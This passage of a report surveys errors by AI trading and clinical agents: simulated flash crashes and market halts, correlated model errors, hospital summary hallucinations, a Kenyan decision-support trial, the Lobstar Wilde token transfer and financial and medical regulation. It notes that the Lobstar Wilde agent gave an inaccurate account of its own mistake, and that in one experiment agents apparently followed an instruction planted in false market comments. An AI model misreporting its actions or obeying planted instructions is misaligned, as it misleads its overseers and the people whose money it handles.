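This crash became much deeper, reaching 35.9%, when 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240. A faster agent would have got a better price for the XYZ shares, but when hundreds of agents speed up, they all sell into the fall sooner and buyers have less time to respond.

### Halts and limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena tested three controls that do not rely on the model's judgment:

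- An automatic halt freezes new orders from agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall within one minute.
- Hard limits cap each holding at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3%.
- A source check lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

The table gives the average deepest fall with DeepSeek agents.

| | False headline | Large sale | 2010-sized crash |
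|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| With the automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| With the hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| With the source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| With the halt and the hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The halt and the hard limits together prevented the crash triggered by the headline and removed the agents' effect on the other two shocks. The source check worked only against the headline, because in the other cases the agents were reacting to genuine prices. With hard limits alone, a flash crash still occurred in 6% of headline runs, because agents could sell on the news before they had lost anything.

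US exchanges already have their own trading pause. In the simulated version, the price must stay within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes, and trading stops for five minutes if the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds. The pause did not start in any of 300 headline runs because the agents' sales were spread over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price and the limits moved down with it. In the 2010-sized crash, trading paused about twice per run. This limited the fall to 12.9%, but the price was still well below the level it would have reached without agents.

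When an agent's losses reach the threshold, the hard limits in the table stop it from trading but leave its shares unsold. Wang and Saxena also tested a stop-loss that sold the shares at the same 3% loss. In 400 of 450 runs, the price then fell by more than half, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their own thresholds. A developer who fixed the published code by adding an ordinary stop-loss could protect one investor but make a crash worse if thousands of people copied the program.

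The controls also interrupt normal trading. In an hour without any shock, the automatic halt stopped trading an average of 0.6 times among 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times among 400 Gemini agents. A less sensitive trigger reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. Wang and Saxena also tested whether halts trap investors in a share that has really lost value, by lowering the true value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their investors ended 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the halt and hard limits, the price settled at the new value.

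### Market size, split orders and commercial products

The number of agents needed for a crash depends on the size of the market. Wang and Saxena compare their simulated market to the market for a thinly traded share. When they made it five times as deep, 1,000 agents caused a crash after the headline in at most 24% of runs, while 1,500 caused one in every run. That many is about 1% of the agent accounts that one American broker has reported, but to cause a crash they would all have to hold the same share and follow the same model's decisions.

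The agents also account for an unusually large part of trading, including almost all the selling after the headline. The value traders know exactly what the stock is worth, never run out of money and never panic. Real markets contain many other traders, who might buy the cheap shares or join the selling, so the simulation could be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

Selling everything in one order makes crashes more likely. When each agent split its sale into four smaller orders, as trading software can do, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, but 400 still did in every run. Differences in timing between agents helped more. When each agent had its own decision interval of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of headline runs, though 600 did in 97%.

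The benefit of the controls depended less on these assumptions. Wang and Saxena varied the market and the agents in 15 ways, and the halt and hard limits always kept the deepest fall within 1.1 percentage points of the fall without agents. But every agent in those runs had the controls, so the results could differ in a market where only some brokers installed them.

Commercial products may have better controls than academic prototypes. Wang and Saxena could not inspect proprietary systems and inferred their weaknesses from similarities in design. Brokers also have to block orders above preset limits, so a real agent would face checks that the published code lacks. Those checks might still allow the simulated crash, because no single order looks excessive when each agent sells only about $30,000 of shares that its investor already owns.

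### Correlated errors and more capable models

One possible way to stop agents from all selling together is to use different models. In Wang and Saxena's market, an equal mix of the three models deepened the 2010-sized crash to 12.8%, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek alone. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) examined how far the errors of different models cancel out.

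If one agent wrongly buys while another wrongly sells, the price hardly moves. Errors are correlated when agents tend to make the same ones at the same time. For N agents whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is:

**(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²**

As more agents join, the term divided by N shrinks, but ρσ² stays the same. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the related argument that a market able to absorb random mistakes may not be able to absorb correlated ones.

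Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and averaged five answers to each. They removed the part of each model's trades that followed the gap between the price and the true value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and combining any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. By this measure, even an unlimited number of such models would reduce error no more than two independent ones would.

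More capable models, as measured by general tests unrelated to trading, had more strongly correlated remainders. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation, so an investment firm that buys models from several suppliers may get less protection than it expects.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 21 pairs compared come from only seven models, so they are not independent. Averaging five answers removes random variation, so individual decisions would be less alike than the averages. The remainder also includes sensible reactions to a price trend or an analyst's opinion, not just error.

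### When agents steady the price

Correlated behaviour can help a market when the shared information is right. Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in one asset, whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Agents received a slightly inaccurate estimate of that value and traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. As agents replaced the random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. When all the traders were agents, the average gap between price and true value was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was smallest with the models that traded most strongly against a wrong price.

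The researchers then added eight false comments to every agent's information in every round, all claiming that the estimate of true value was 25% to 30% too high. The gap between price and true value grew as more agents joined, and in a market made up entirely of agents it was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42% of Sonnet's trades moved the price towards true value when the comments were false, whereas every trade did when the comments were mixed and general.

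The false comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so the agents may have been obeying that instruction more than misjudging evidence. A wrong value from a shared data provider could have a similar effect without an attacker, but the experiment did not test that.

The argument that better models can make markets less stable combines findings from separate experiments that more capable models act more alike and that agents acting alike on bad information destabilise prices. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models in the simulated market, traded in the wrong direction most often. This fits the argument, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Ross and colleagues also simulated only one asset and did not test how the effect changes with the number of agents.

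Agents can also destabilise prices without false information. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), agents in a simulated market bought because prices were rising, which created bubbles. Prompts that discouraged this made the bubbles much smaller, and prompts that encouraged it made them larger.

### Do agents act alike outside simulations?

*TrustTrade* (2026) reports that trading agents in identical market conditions frequently made different decisions. Barton and colleagues repeated 280 recorded situations and required a trade each time. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of them, and two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. Such variation would spread trades out and make a crash less likely.

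A strong shared signal may overcome it. In the laboratory's first fleet, agents running a single Qwen model traded small cryptocurrency tokens with real money for three weeks. In one hour, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token. Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 occasions on which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes, but this is weaker evidence of herding because the fleet averaged about 100 transactions every ten minutes.

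Their later fleet offers some support for controls outside the model. Asking agents to state how far the price could move before liquidation did not shrink their positions. Fixed exits at a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved the average result by 0.39% per position, but the agents still made no profit. Most of these accounts used practice money, so their sales could not move the price, and the result does not contradict the collapse that stop-loss sales caused in Wang and Saxena's market.

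Even a control outside the model can fail if it depends on an API call. During one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions in the later fleet had no protective exit because the requests to set one exceeded a quota and the software could not retry them.

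## Reports from deployed systems

Experiments leave out many of the conditions that determine whether an error does harm, such as how busy the staff are and whether anyone notices in time. Reports from clinics and trading accounts include these conditions, and they can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for.

Reports from deployed systems are a poor guide to how often errors happen. Ten reported errors could come from a thousand uses or ten million, and hospitals and brokers rarely publish the number of uses. Most silent failures go unreported because nobody notices them. The cause of a reported error can also stay unclear. If a patient receives the wrong dose after software summarised her record, the summary may have been wrong, or the doctor may have misread a correct one.

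Most of the clinical evidence also comes from systems that only summarise or advise.

| Where | What the system does | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| A group of seven hospitals | Summarises a patient's notes | No |
| NYU Langone, New York | Drafts summaries of hospital stays | No |
| Stanford Health Care, California | Drafts summaries of hospital stays | Yes, but a doctor decides what to do with each draft |
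| Penda Health, Kenya | Comments on a clinician's entries | No |
| A cryptocurrency wallet | Buys and sends tokens | Yes |
| Retail brokerage accounts | Places trades | Yes |

### A summary tool in seven hospitals

In August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues posted a study of IP Insights, a tool that summarises patients' notes inside Epic's hospital record software. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), they examined 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters. They built an agent that split each summary into single facts and flagged the ones it judged to be hallucinated.

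This detector, developed on 30 summaries, agreed with doctors' judgments on 97% of 295 facts in five more summaries. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 facts in the other 671 summaries, or about seven of the 60 facts in an average summary.

Yesil Science concludes that the tool fabricated nearly one fact in eight, but an automated count cannot establish that. Assuming the five summaries were typical, the true rate would be about 9% if every disagreement with the doctors was a false alarm, and about 15% if every one was a missed error. Five summaries are too few to determine the true rate, and the rate counts a wrong admission time the same as a wrong drug.

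Error rates depend heavily on how errors are counted. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models. They found hallucinations in 1.47% and omissions at a rate of 3.45%, and considered 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. These results do not contradict error rates counted per fact in summaries of long records, because a sentence can contain several facts and writing a note is a different task from summarising a record.

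The Epic tool used an average of 5.8% of a patient's notes. Hospital notes repeat a lot, so a good summary does not need them all, but a fact that appears only once, such as a drug reaction recorded by a night nurse, is easy to miss. If the tool picked notes at random, it would miss such a fact 94% of the time and a fact repeated in ten notes 55% of the time. The real risk should be lower if the tool favours important notes, but a doctor who reads only the summary cannot tell what the other notes contain.

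When the request was repeated, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 38% of 385 regenerated pairs. A hospital could not use such differences to pick out unreliable summaries, because it would have to send most summaries for review.

In a survey, 98% of clinicians found the tool easy to use and 46% felt comfortable relying on it with little checking. The 46% seems high for a tool with about seven flagged facts per summary, though Yesil Science interprets it as a sign of distrust.

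### Do doctors correct the drafts?

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, studied another tool in Epic's software in 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone. Junior doctors changed a smaller share of the text when a model had written the first draft. Senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in those summaries than in the ones people had drafted, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. A hospital that judged drafts by how little editing they needed would have wrongly concluded that the model's were better.

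Stanford's results were more encouraging. Its system, the only one of these clinical tools whose developers call it agentic, wrote summaries overnight and emailed them to the doctors on one ward, who could use, edit or ignore them. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the researchers saw minimal safety risk after ten weeks and found lower burnout, though doctors saved little time. Hughes, who covers health technology, adds that hospitals could respond to the time saved by demanding more of doctors, which would cancel out the lower burnout. The ward had only 11 senior doctors, and doctors reported the safety outcomes themselves, so the study could have missed any error they overlooked.

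Even rare errors could affect many patients, because hospitals use these tools so heavily. Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), a company paper that argues for outside evaluation, reports that Epic's chart summaries are used more than 16 million times a month. If one in 100,000 of those uses led to a harmful decision, there would be more than 160 harmful decisions a month. They would be spread over so many hospitals that no single hospital would be likely to see a pattern.

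### Advice in Kenyan clinics

In Nairobi, Penda Health's clinics tested whether a model's advice reduces errors in live care. Most of their patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Each time an officer finishes a part of the record, the software sends the entries to GPT-4o. The model returns a green, yellow or red rating, with a reason and a suggested action. A red rating opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge, but the officer makes every decision. The system, AI Consult, is not an agent because it cannot place orders or choose what to look up.

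*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Penda gave the decision support tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, then rated the records of 5,666 visits.

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | Visits needed to avoid one error |
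|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the panel found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The ratings were fairly subjective, and two doctors who rated the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than by chance. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, selected the panel and took part in the analysis.

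Fewer recorded errors did not clearly lead to healthier patients. Penda telephoned patients eight days later, and 3.8% in the group with the tool said they were no better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later randomised trial of the same tool, which measured treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of 4,693 patients with the tool and 2.0% of 4,654 without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. As in the first study, notes and treatment plans were better with the tool, but the trial did not prove a benefit to patients.

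### Faults that appeared only in use

Penda had tested the tool extensively before the launch, but it found one serious fault only when its staff watched officers at work. So many clinics were calling the model at once that responses slowed, and advice arrived after the officer had moved on. A test with one user at a time could not have revealed this delay. Engineers rewrote the software and brought the average response time below three seconds.

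Officers also missed good advice or were not persuaded by it. During the first month, officers with the tool left a red rating unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as officers who could not see the ratings. The share fell to 20% after Penda improved the tool's reliability and began coaching officers and showing them how they compared with colleagues.

In that first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died. The model had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not tell whether the officer saw them, because red alerts were not reliably visible at the time and the software did not yet record whether anyone had acknowledged them. The model's advice was sound, so this case would have counted as a success in a test of the model alone.

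Among visits where the tool's last treatment rating was green, the panel still found a treatment error in 34%, compared with 68% where it was red.

Staff filed only 12 patient safety reports during the study, although about 20,000 visits contained a treatment error if the rated sample was typical. Most of those errors probably did no harm, and the reports mainly concern harm and near misses, but a hospital that relied on reports would miss almost all of the errors the panel found. Reviewers concluded that the tool's advice had not caused harm in any of the 12 cases. In three cases, the tool had failed to suggest a safer option, and in one of these a patient in early pregnancy received a drug that is unsafe at that stage.

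In the later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They judged that the officer's decision to follow, partly follow or ignore the advice was justified in only 28% of cases. Leaving the final decision to the officer is therefore a weak safeguard, at least for this kind of alert.

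Neither study can rule out rare harm. The trial recorded six deaths, and reviewers linked none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which detecting a modest difference in such rare events required more than 100,000 patients.

### Incident reports and unauthorised agents

American hospitals have no central count of AI errors. In August 2026, ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, extended its reporting network to cover them and asked hospitals to report near misses as well as errors that reached a patient. It investigates each report and warns manufacturers and regulators about the hazards it finds. The reports could reveal causes and recurring faults, but a voluntary scheme can't produce an error rate unless hospitals also say how often they use each tool.

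ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for safety, quality or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure, which would fit with many errors being silent. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Few of these errors are likely to have involved agents, because the tools respondents encountered most often were chatbots, decision support and programs that write notes from conversations. ECRI ranked AI in diagnosis first among its ten main patient safety concerns for 2026, and failure to recognise and report harm fifth.

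Agents are entering hospitals, sometimes without approval. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 officials responsible for security and AI strategy in healthcare. Of these, 28% said their organisations already had agents in production, 44% said they were testing them, and 72% said staff were deploying agents or ordinary AI tools without formal approval from the IT department. Imprivata, which sells digital security, commissioned the survey. If the 72% figure is even roughly right, many hospitals could not list the systems whose errors they are supposed to report.

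The incidents that Bettelheim describes concern privacy and security, not treatment. In 2024, an automated assistant joined a meeting of doctors at an Ontario hospital through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital. The assistant used an outdated mailing list, and every email was a valid write action. If an agent similarly sent a test result to a patient's former doctor, the message would arrive without an error and the current doctor might never see the result.

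### An overdose that passed every check

Several people can fail to catch a misread field, even in software that doesn't use AI. In 2013, a hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. Robert Wachter, a doctor there, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

1. The boy needed one 160 mg tablet twice a day. He weighed 38.6 kg, and hospital policy required weight-based doses for children under 40 kg, so his doctor ordered 5 mg per kilogram, or 193 mg.
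2. That did not match a tablet, so a pharmacist asked the doctor to order 160 mg instead.
3. The doctor typed 160 without noticing that the field was still set to milligrams per kilogram. The software multiplied 160 by 38.6 and created an order for 6,176 mg.
4. The doctor and the pharmacist each received an overdose alert and dismissed it. Both were used to large numbers of unimportant alerts.
5. A robot packed 38½ tablets, exactly as ordered.
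6. The nurse found the number strange but scanned the barcode, and the software confirmed that the tablets matched the order.

The boy took them all and had a seizure, but he survived.

The order had the right number but the wrong unit, the same kind of error an agent makes when it reads pence as pounds. The robot and the barcode scanner worked correctly, but they compared the tablets with the order, so they could not detect an error in the order itself. The barcode check may have made things worse by reassuring a nurse who had doubts.

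An agent that places an order and then reads it back from the record is doing the same kind of check as the barcode check. Reading the order back can confirm that it exists, which would catch the missing orders in PhysicianBench, but not that the dose is what the doctor meant. A useful check has to compare the order with something independent of it, such as the patient's previous dose or the maximum safe dose.

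### A gift of 52 million tokens

The best-documented financial error by a deployed agent also began with a misread number. On 22 February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger about $300 worth of a cryptocurrency token but sent its entire holding. Its developer, Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, described the failure in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash.

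Pash had given the agent a wallet holding $50,000, a social media account and tools for buying and selling tokens. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online.

The first failure was obvious because the provider of the agent's model rejected every request after the agent's software produced a function name over the 200-character limit. Pash had to start a new session, which erased the agent's working memory, and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent relearned its habit of giving tokens away, but it did not learn that it already owned about 52 million tokens.

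A stranger then asked for 4 SOL, about $320 in another cryptocurrency. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of its own token and checked its balance only afterwards. It mistook the 52 million tokens in the wallet for the ones it had just bought and sent them all.

In the classification of tool-call errors, this is a misread result that led to a wrong write action. The purchase worked, the balance was correct and current, and the transfer went through. Checking the balance before the purchase as well would have revealed the mistake. The software was supposed to save important facts before its memory filled up, but the session crashed and that step never ran. Restarting fixed the crash but made the later mistake possible, and that mistake gave no visible sign of failure.

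### Conflicting accounts of the transfer

Reports disagree about how much the agent lost, and an incident database that lists one dollar figure omits the differences in source and timing. ForkLog and Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) report that the figure of about $250,000 comes from the agent's own posts. SolanaFloor, a cryptocurrency news site, valued the tokens at about $441,000 at the time of the transfer, and Pash put the loss at roughly $450,000. The recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes for only roughly $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers. The same tokens would have been worth almost $550,000 after the price later rose.

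The agent's description of its own mistake was also unreliable. It wrote that it had meant to send $4, although the request was for 4 SOL and it had just bought about $300 worth of tokens.

Some reports give a different cause. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, states that the agent misinterpreted the request for a donation. Finder also describes a misread instruction. In Pash's account, the agent understood the request but misread its balance. A developer who relied on the database entry might improve how an agent interprets requests without fixing the actual fault.

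HODLFM reports a rival explanation from an online commentator, who suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misplaced a decimal point and sent 52.439 million. That would require the agent's whole holding to have been almost exactly 1,000 times the intended gift, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Pash's explanation accounts for why the agent sent everything, but it comes from one person with an interest in the matter, and independent investigators would need the agent's full log to confirm it.

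### The same kind of error at a large broker

Losing track of a holding can cost far more when software trades quickly. The American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission identified the cause in an October 2013 order.

Knight had installed new trading code on only seven of its eight servers because a technician missed one. The new code used a setting that had once switched on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the setting switched the old function on again. That function split a customer's order into many small ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough. A change in 2005 had disconnected the part that kept count, so it never stopped. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

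The trades were all valid, and the exchanges executed them. Before the market opened, Knight's software had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too and increased the losses.

Neither Knight's software nor Lobstar Wilde had a correct count of what it had already bought. In both cases, an attempt to fix a visible problem created another. Knight's program repeated one error rapidly, while an agent that takes four minutes per decision would make only about 11 decisions in 45 minutes. But an agent can pass a single wrong instruction to fast trading software, and the simulated crashes showed that many agents can make the same error at once.

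### Trading contests with real money

Public contests give models real money to trade. The best known is Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 ran in the autumn of 2025. Six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures for about two and a half weeks. Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 about 5%. The other four lost money, and GPT-5 lost the most, about 63%.

Such results are weak evidence of skill. An account trading at a leverage of 5 in an asset with 60% annual volatility would typically gain or lose about 65% in 17 days, so luck alone could produce every result in the contest. Each model also had only one account.

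The contest's profit ranking does not show whether a model read its data correctly, because a trade based on a misread price can still make money. Nof1 wrote in its notes that in early tests it listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them in the opposite order even though the prompt stated the order. A model that does this mistakes a falling price for a rising one. The problem went away when Nof1 reversed the list.

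The larger cryptocurrency fleets that Barton and colleagues studied provide better evidence, because the researchers had logs from thousands of agents.

### Retail accounts and banks

Many ordinary investors now use trading agents. Robinhood, an American broker, had reported more than 150,000 agent accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. Finder lists Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull as companies that introduced trading agents for retail customers in 2026.

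Calculating an error rate would require the number of trades and a way to identify the wrong ones, as well as the number of accounts. Finder found that all five companies place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Robinhood states that it does not control, supervise or audit the agents that customers connect, but it restricts them to a separately funded account, which limits the possible loss. It also notifies the customer of each trade, and its support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did.

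That comparison could help explain an individual case, but only after a customer has noticed something wrong. If one account in 10,000 had a serious error each month, Robinhood would have about 15 such errors a month. Many of the affected customers might blame the market for their losses, especially if the agent bought the right share based on an old price.

Banks' public statements are even harder to use as evidence. BNY, a large American bank, told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that it had dozens of "digital employees" with their own logins, including some that checked payment instructions. Another bank might use a different name for similar software, or call a simple chatbot an agent. *An agentic bank* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises scepticism about banks' claims of AI adoption, because the industry has neither a clear definition nor a good way to measure the return.

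Wang and Saxena cite a survey by Wolters Kluwer, a compliance software vendor, that found 72% of American banks lacked either an emergency shutdown for their AI models or a procedure for reporting failures. The figure does not show how many lacked each one. If a bank has no reporting procedure, a lack of reported failures is not evidence that its agents work.

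## What medical and financial rules already require

Most medical and financial rules do not mention language-model agents. They regulate products by the maker's intended use and firms by the services they provide. The same mistake can therefore break a rule in one setting and be covered by none in another.

One kind of silent failure shows how the rules differ. A search returns nothing, and the agent acts on the empty result. In the clinical case, an agent searches a patient's record for allergies before ordering an antibiotic. The hospital stores her penicillin allergy under a local code, so the search runs without an error but returns an empty list. The agent then orders amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

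In the financial case, an agent checks how many XYZ shares a client owns before buying more. It queries her second account, which is empty, and concludes that she owns none. It then buys £50,000 worth, although she already has £50,000 worth, the most she wants in any one company.

### When an agent is a medical device

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software, but in 2016 Congress exempted some programs that support clinical decisions. Two law firms' summaries, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), cover the criteria. Exempt software must meet all four:

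1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

An agent that only suggests amoxicillin to a doctor might qualify for the exemption. It could give its reasons, including "no allergies found", and she could compare them with a guideline. But she would not discover the allergy the agent missed unless she also opened the record. An agent that places the order itself has a much weaker claim, because no professional reviews its recommendation before it takes effect.

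*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the FDA's current interpretation of the criteria. Under this guidance, the FDA's existing digital health policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. The guidance replaced a 2022 version that, according to Covington, critics believed imposed conditions Congress had not.

*Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that under the new version of the guidance, the FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health professional. An agent that recommends only amoxicillin might benefit. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA's commissioner presented the change as a way to promote AI innovation, although the guidance does not specifically mention AI.

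If the agent is a medical device, its maker must control its risks, investigate complaints and report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused. Hospitals have reporting duties too. But staff can report an injury as device-related only if they suspect the device, and a doctor who sees an allergic reaction may assume that the patient's allergy was unknown rather than suspect the agent.

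Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, whether software counts as a medical device also depends on the purpose its maker intends. Software that only stores records or runs a simple search is not a device, but software that interprets a patient's data to guide treatment usually is. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that a program that checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses can be a device. Software that informs treatment decisions generally needs approval from an independent assessor, and the requirements are stricter if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death.

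The EU's AI Act will add further duties for AI in such devices, including automatic logs and human oversight, but they do not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, before most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems would have begun. The National Law Review reports that these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include trading or investment advice.

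Great Britain's medical device regulator applies a similar test of intended purpose. The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two clinical safety standards for health software, which can apply even if the software is not a medical device. DCB0129 covers the company that makes the software, and DCB0160 covers the hospital or practice that uses it.

Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in managing such risks. It must also keep a log of hazards and write a safety case, which sets out the evidence that the software is safe enough to use. The hospital must consider its own circumstances as well as the supplier's analysis. This matters in the allergy case, because a supplier may not know how a particular hospital codes allergies.

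### A hazard analysis, step by step

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, sets out broadly the same method as the two NHS standards. It distinguishes a hazard (something that could cause harm), a hazardous situation (a person's exposure to it) and the harm itself. In the clinical case, the hazard is missing allergy data, the hazardous situation is a patient with a penicillin allergy receiving amoxicillin, and the harm is a severe allergic reaction.

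The maker of the ordering agent would work through these steps:

1. Describe what the agent is for, who will use it and how they might foreseeably misuse it. For example, busy doctors might approve its orders without reading them.
2. List the hazards, and the sequence of events by which each could injure someone.
3. Estimate how likely each injury is and how severe it would be.
4. Compare the result with a limit set in advance. The standard requires such a limit but leaves the maker to choose it.
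5. Reduce the risk, preferably by making the design itself safer. Protective barriers come next, and warnings to users come last.
6. Check that each measure works and does not create a new hazard.
7. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, then collect information after release and revise the analysis when it turns out to be wrong.

Some invented figures illustrate the third step. Suppose the agent places 100,000 antibiotic orders a year, and 8% of them, or 8,000, are for patients with a recorded penicillin allergy. The search misses the allergy record in one in 200 of these cases, or 40. The agent chooses a penicillin in half of those 40 cases, and pharmacists and nurses stop 15 of the 20 orders, so five patients receive the drug. If 5% of patients like these have a severe reaction, the agent causes one about every four years.

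Hospitals can reduce this risk by using FHIR to record "no known allergy" as a separate entry. Ordinary code could then hold any antibiotic order if the search found neither an allergy nor that entry. If this stopped 95% of the dangerous orders, severe reactions would fall to about one every 80 years. But if most patients without allergies had no such entry, doctors would face thousands of unnecessary holds and might start dismissing them, as the staff in San Francisco did with overdose alerts.

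The method depends on somebody thinking of the hazard. A team that lists "the allergy service is unavailable" but not "the allergy service returns an empty list" could complete every step and still miss the error. The method also needs an estimate of how often silent failures occur. If analysts cannot make one, they can assume that the failure will happen and judge the risk by how severe the failure would be.

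### Controls on trades and duties on advice

In the United States, brokers that send orders to an exchange must follow the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They must use automatic checks to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders whose price or size looks wrong, and apparent duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself, so a customer's agent cannot switch them off. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital.

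The checks would probably let the order in the XYZ case through, because the price is normal and £50,000 is unlikely to exceed a limit if the client has the money. They would be more likely to stop the £1 million order from the agent that confused pounds with pence.

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, has rules for algorithmic trading, in which a computer decides such things as whether to place an order, when and at what price, with little or no human involvement. An agent that chooses and places its own trades fits this description. An investment firm that uses one must test it, limit the price and size of its orders, monitor its trading in real time and be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. This last requirement, a kill switch, would not help the client, because her purchase has already gone through. The UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

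Rules on advice fit the XYZ error better because they concern the client's situation. American brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, and investment advisers owe their clients duties of care and loyalty. MiFID II requires firms that give investment advice or manage portfolios to find out about each client's finances and goals and to make sure their advice and decisions suit that client. Britain's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

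A firm whose own agent bought the extra shares would therefore struggle to defend the purchase. The EU's securities regulator said in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. If the client's own agent had sent the order to a broker that gave no advice, these duties would mostly not apply.

### Guidance for banks

From 2011, American regulators' main guidance on checking banks' models was a letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies recommend that banks validate conventional models (usually before first use), compare their outputs with real outcomes, keep monitoring them and have independent experts critique them. The same principles apply to models bought from a supplier.

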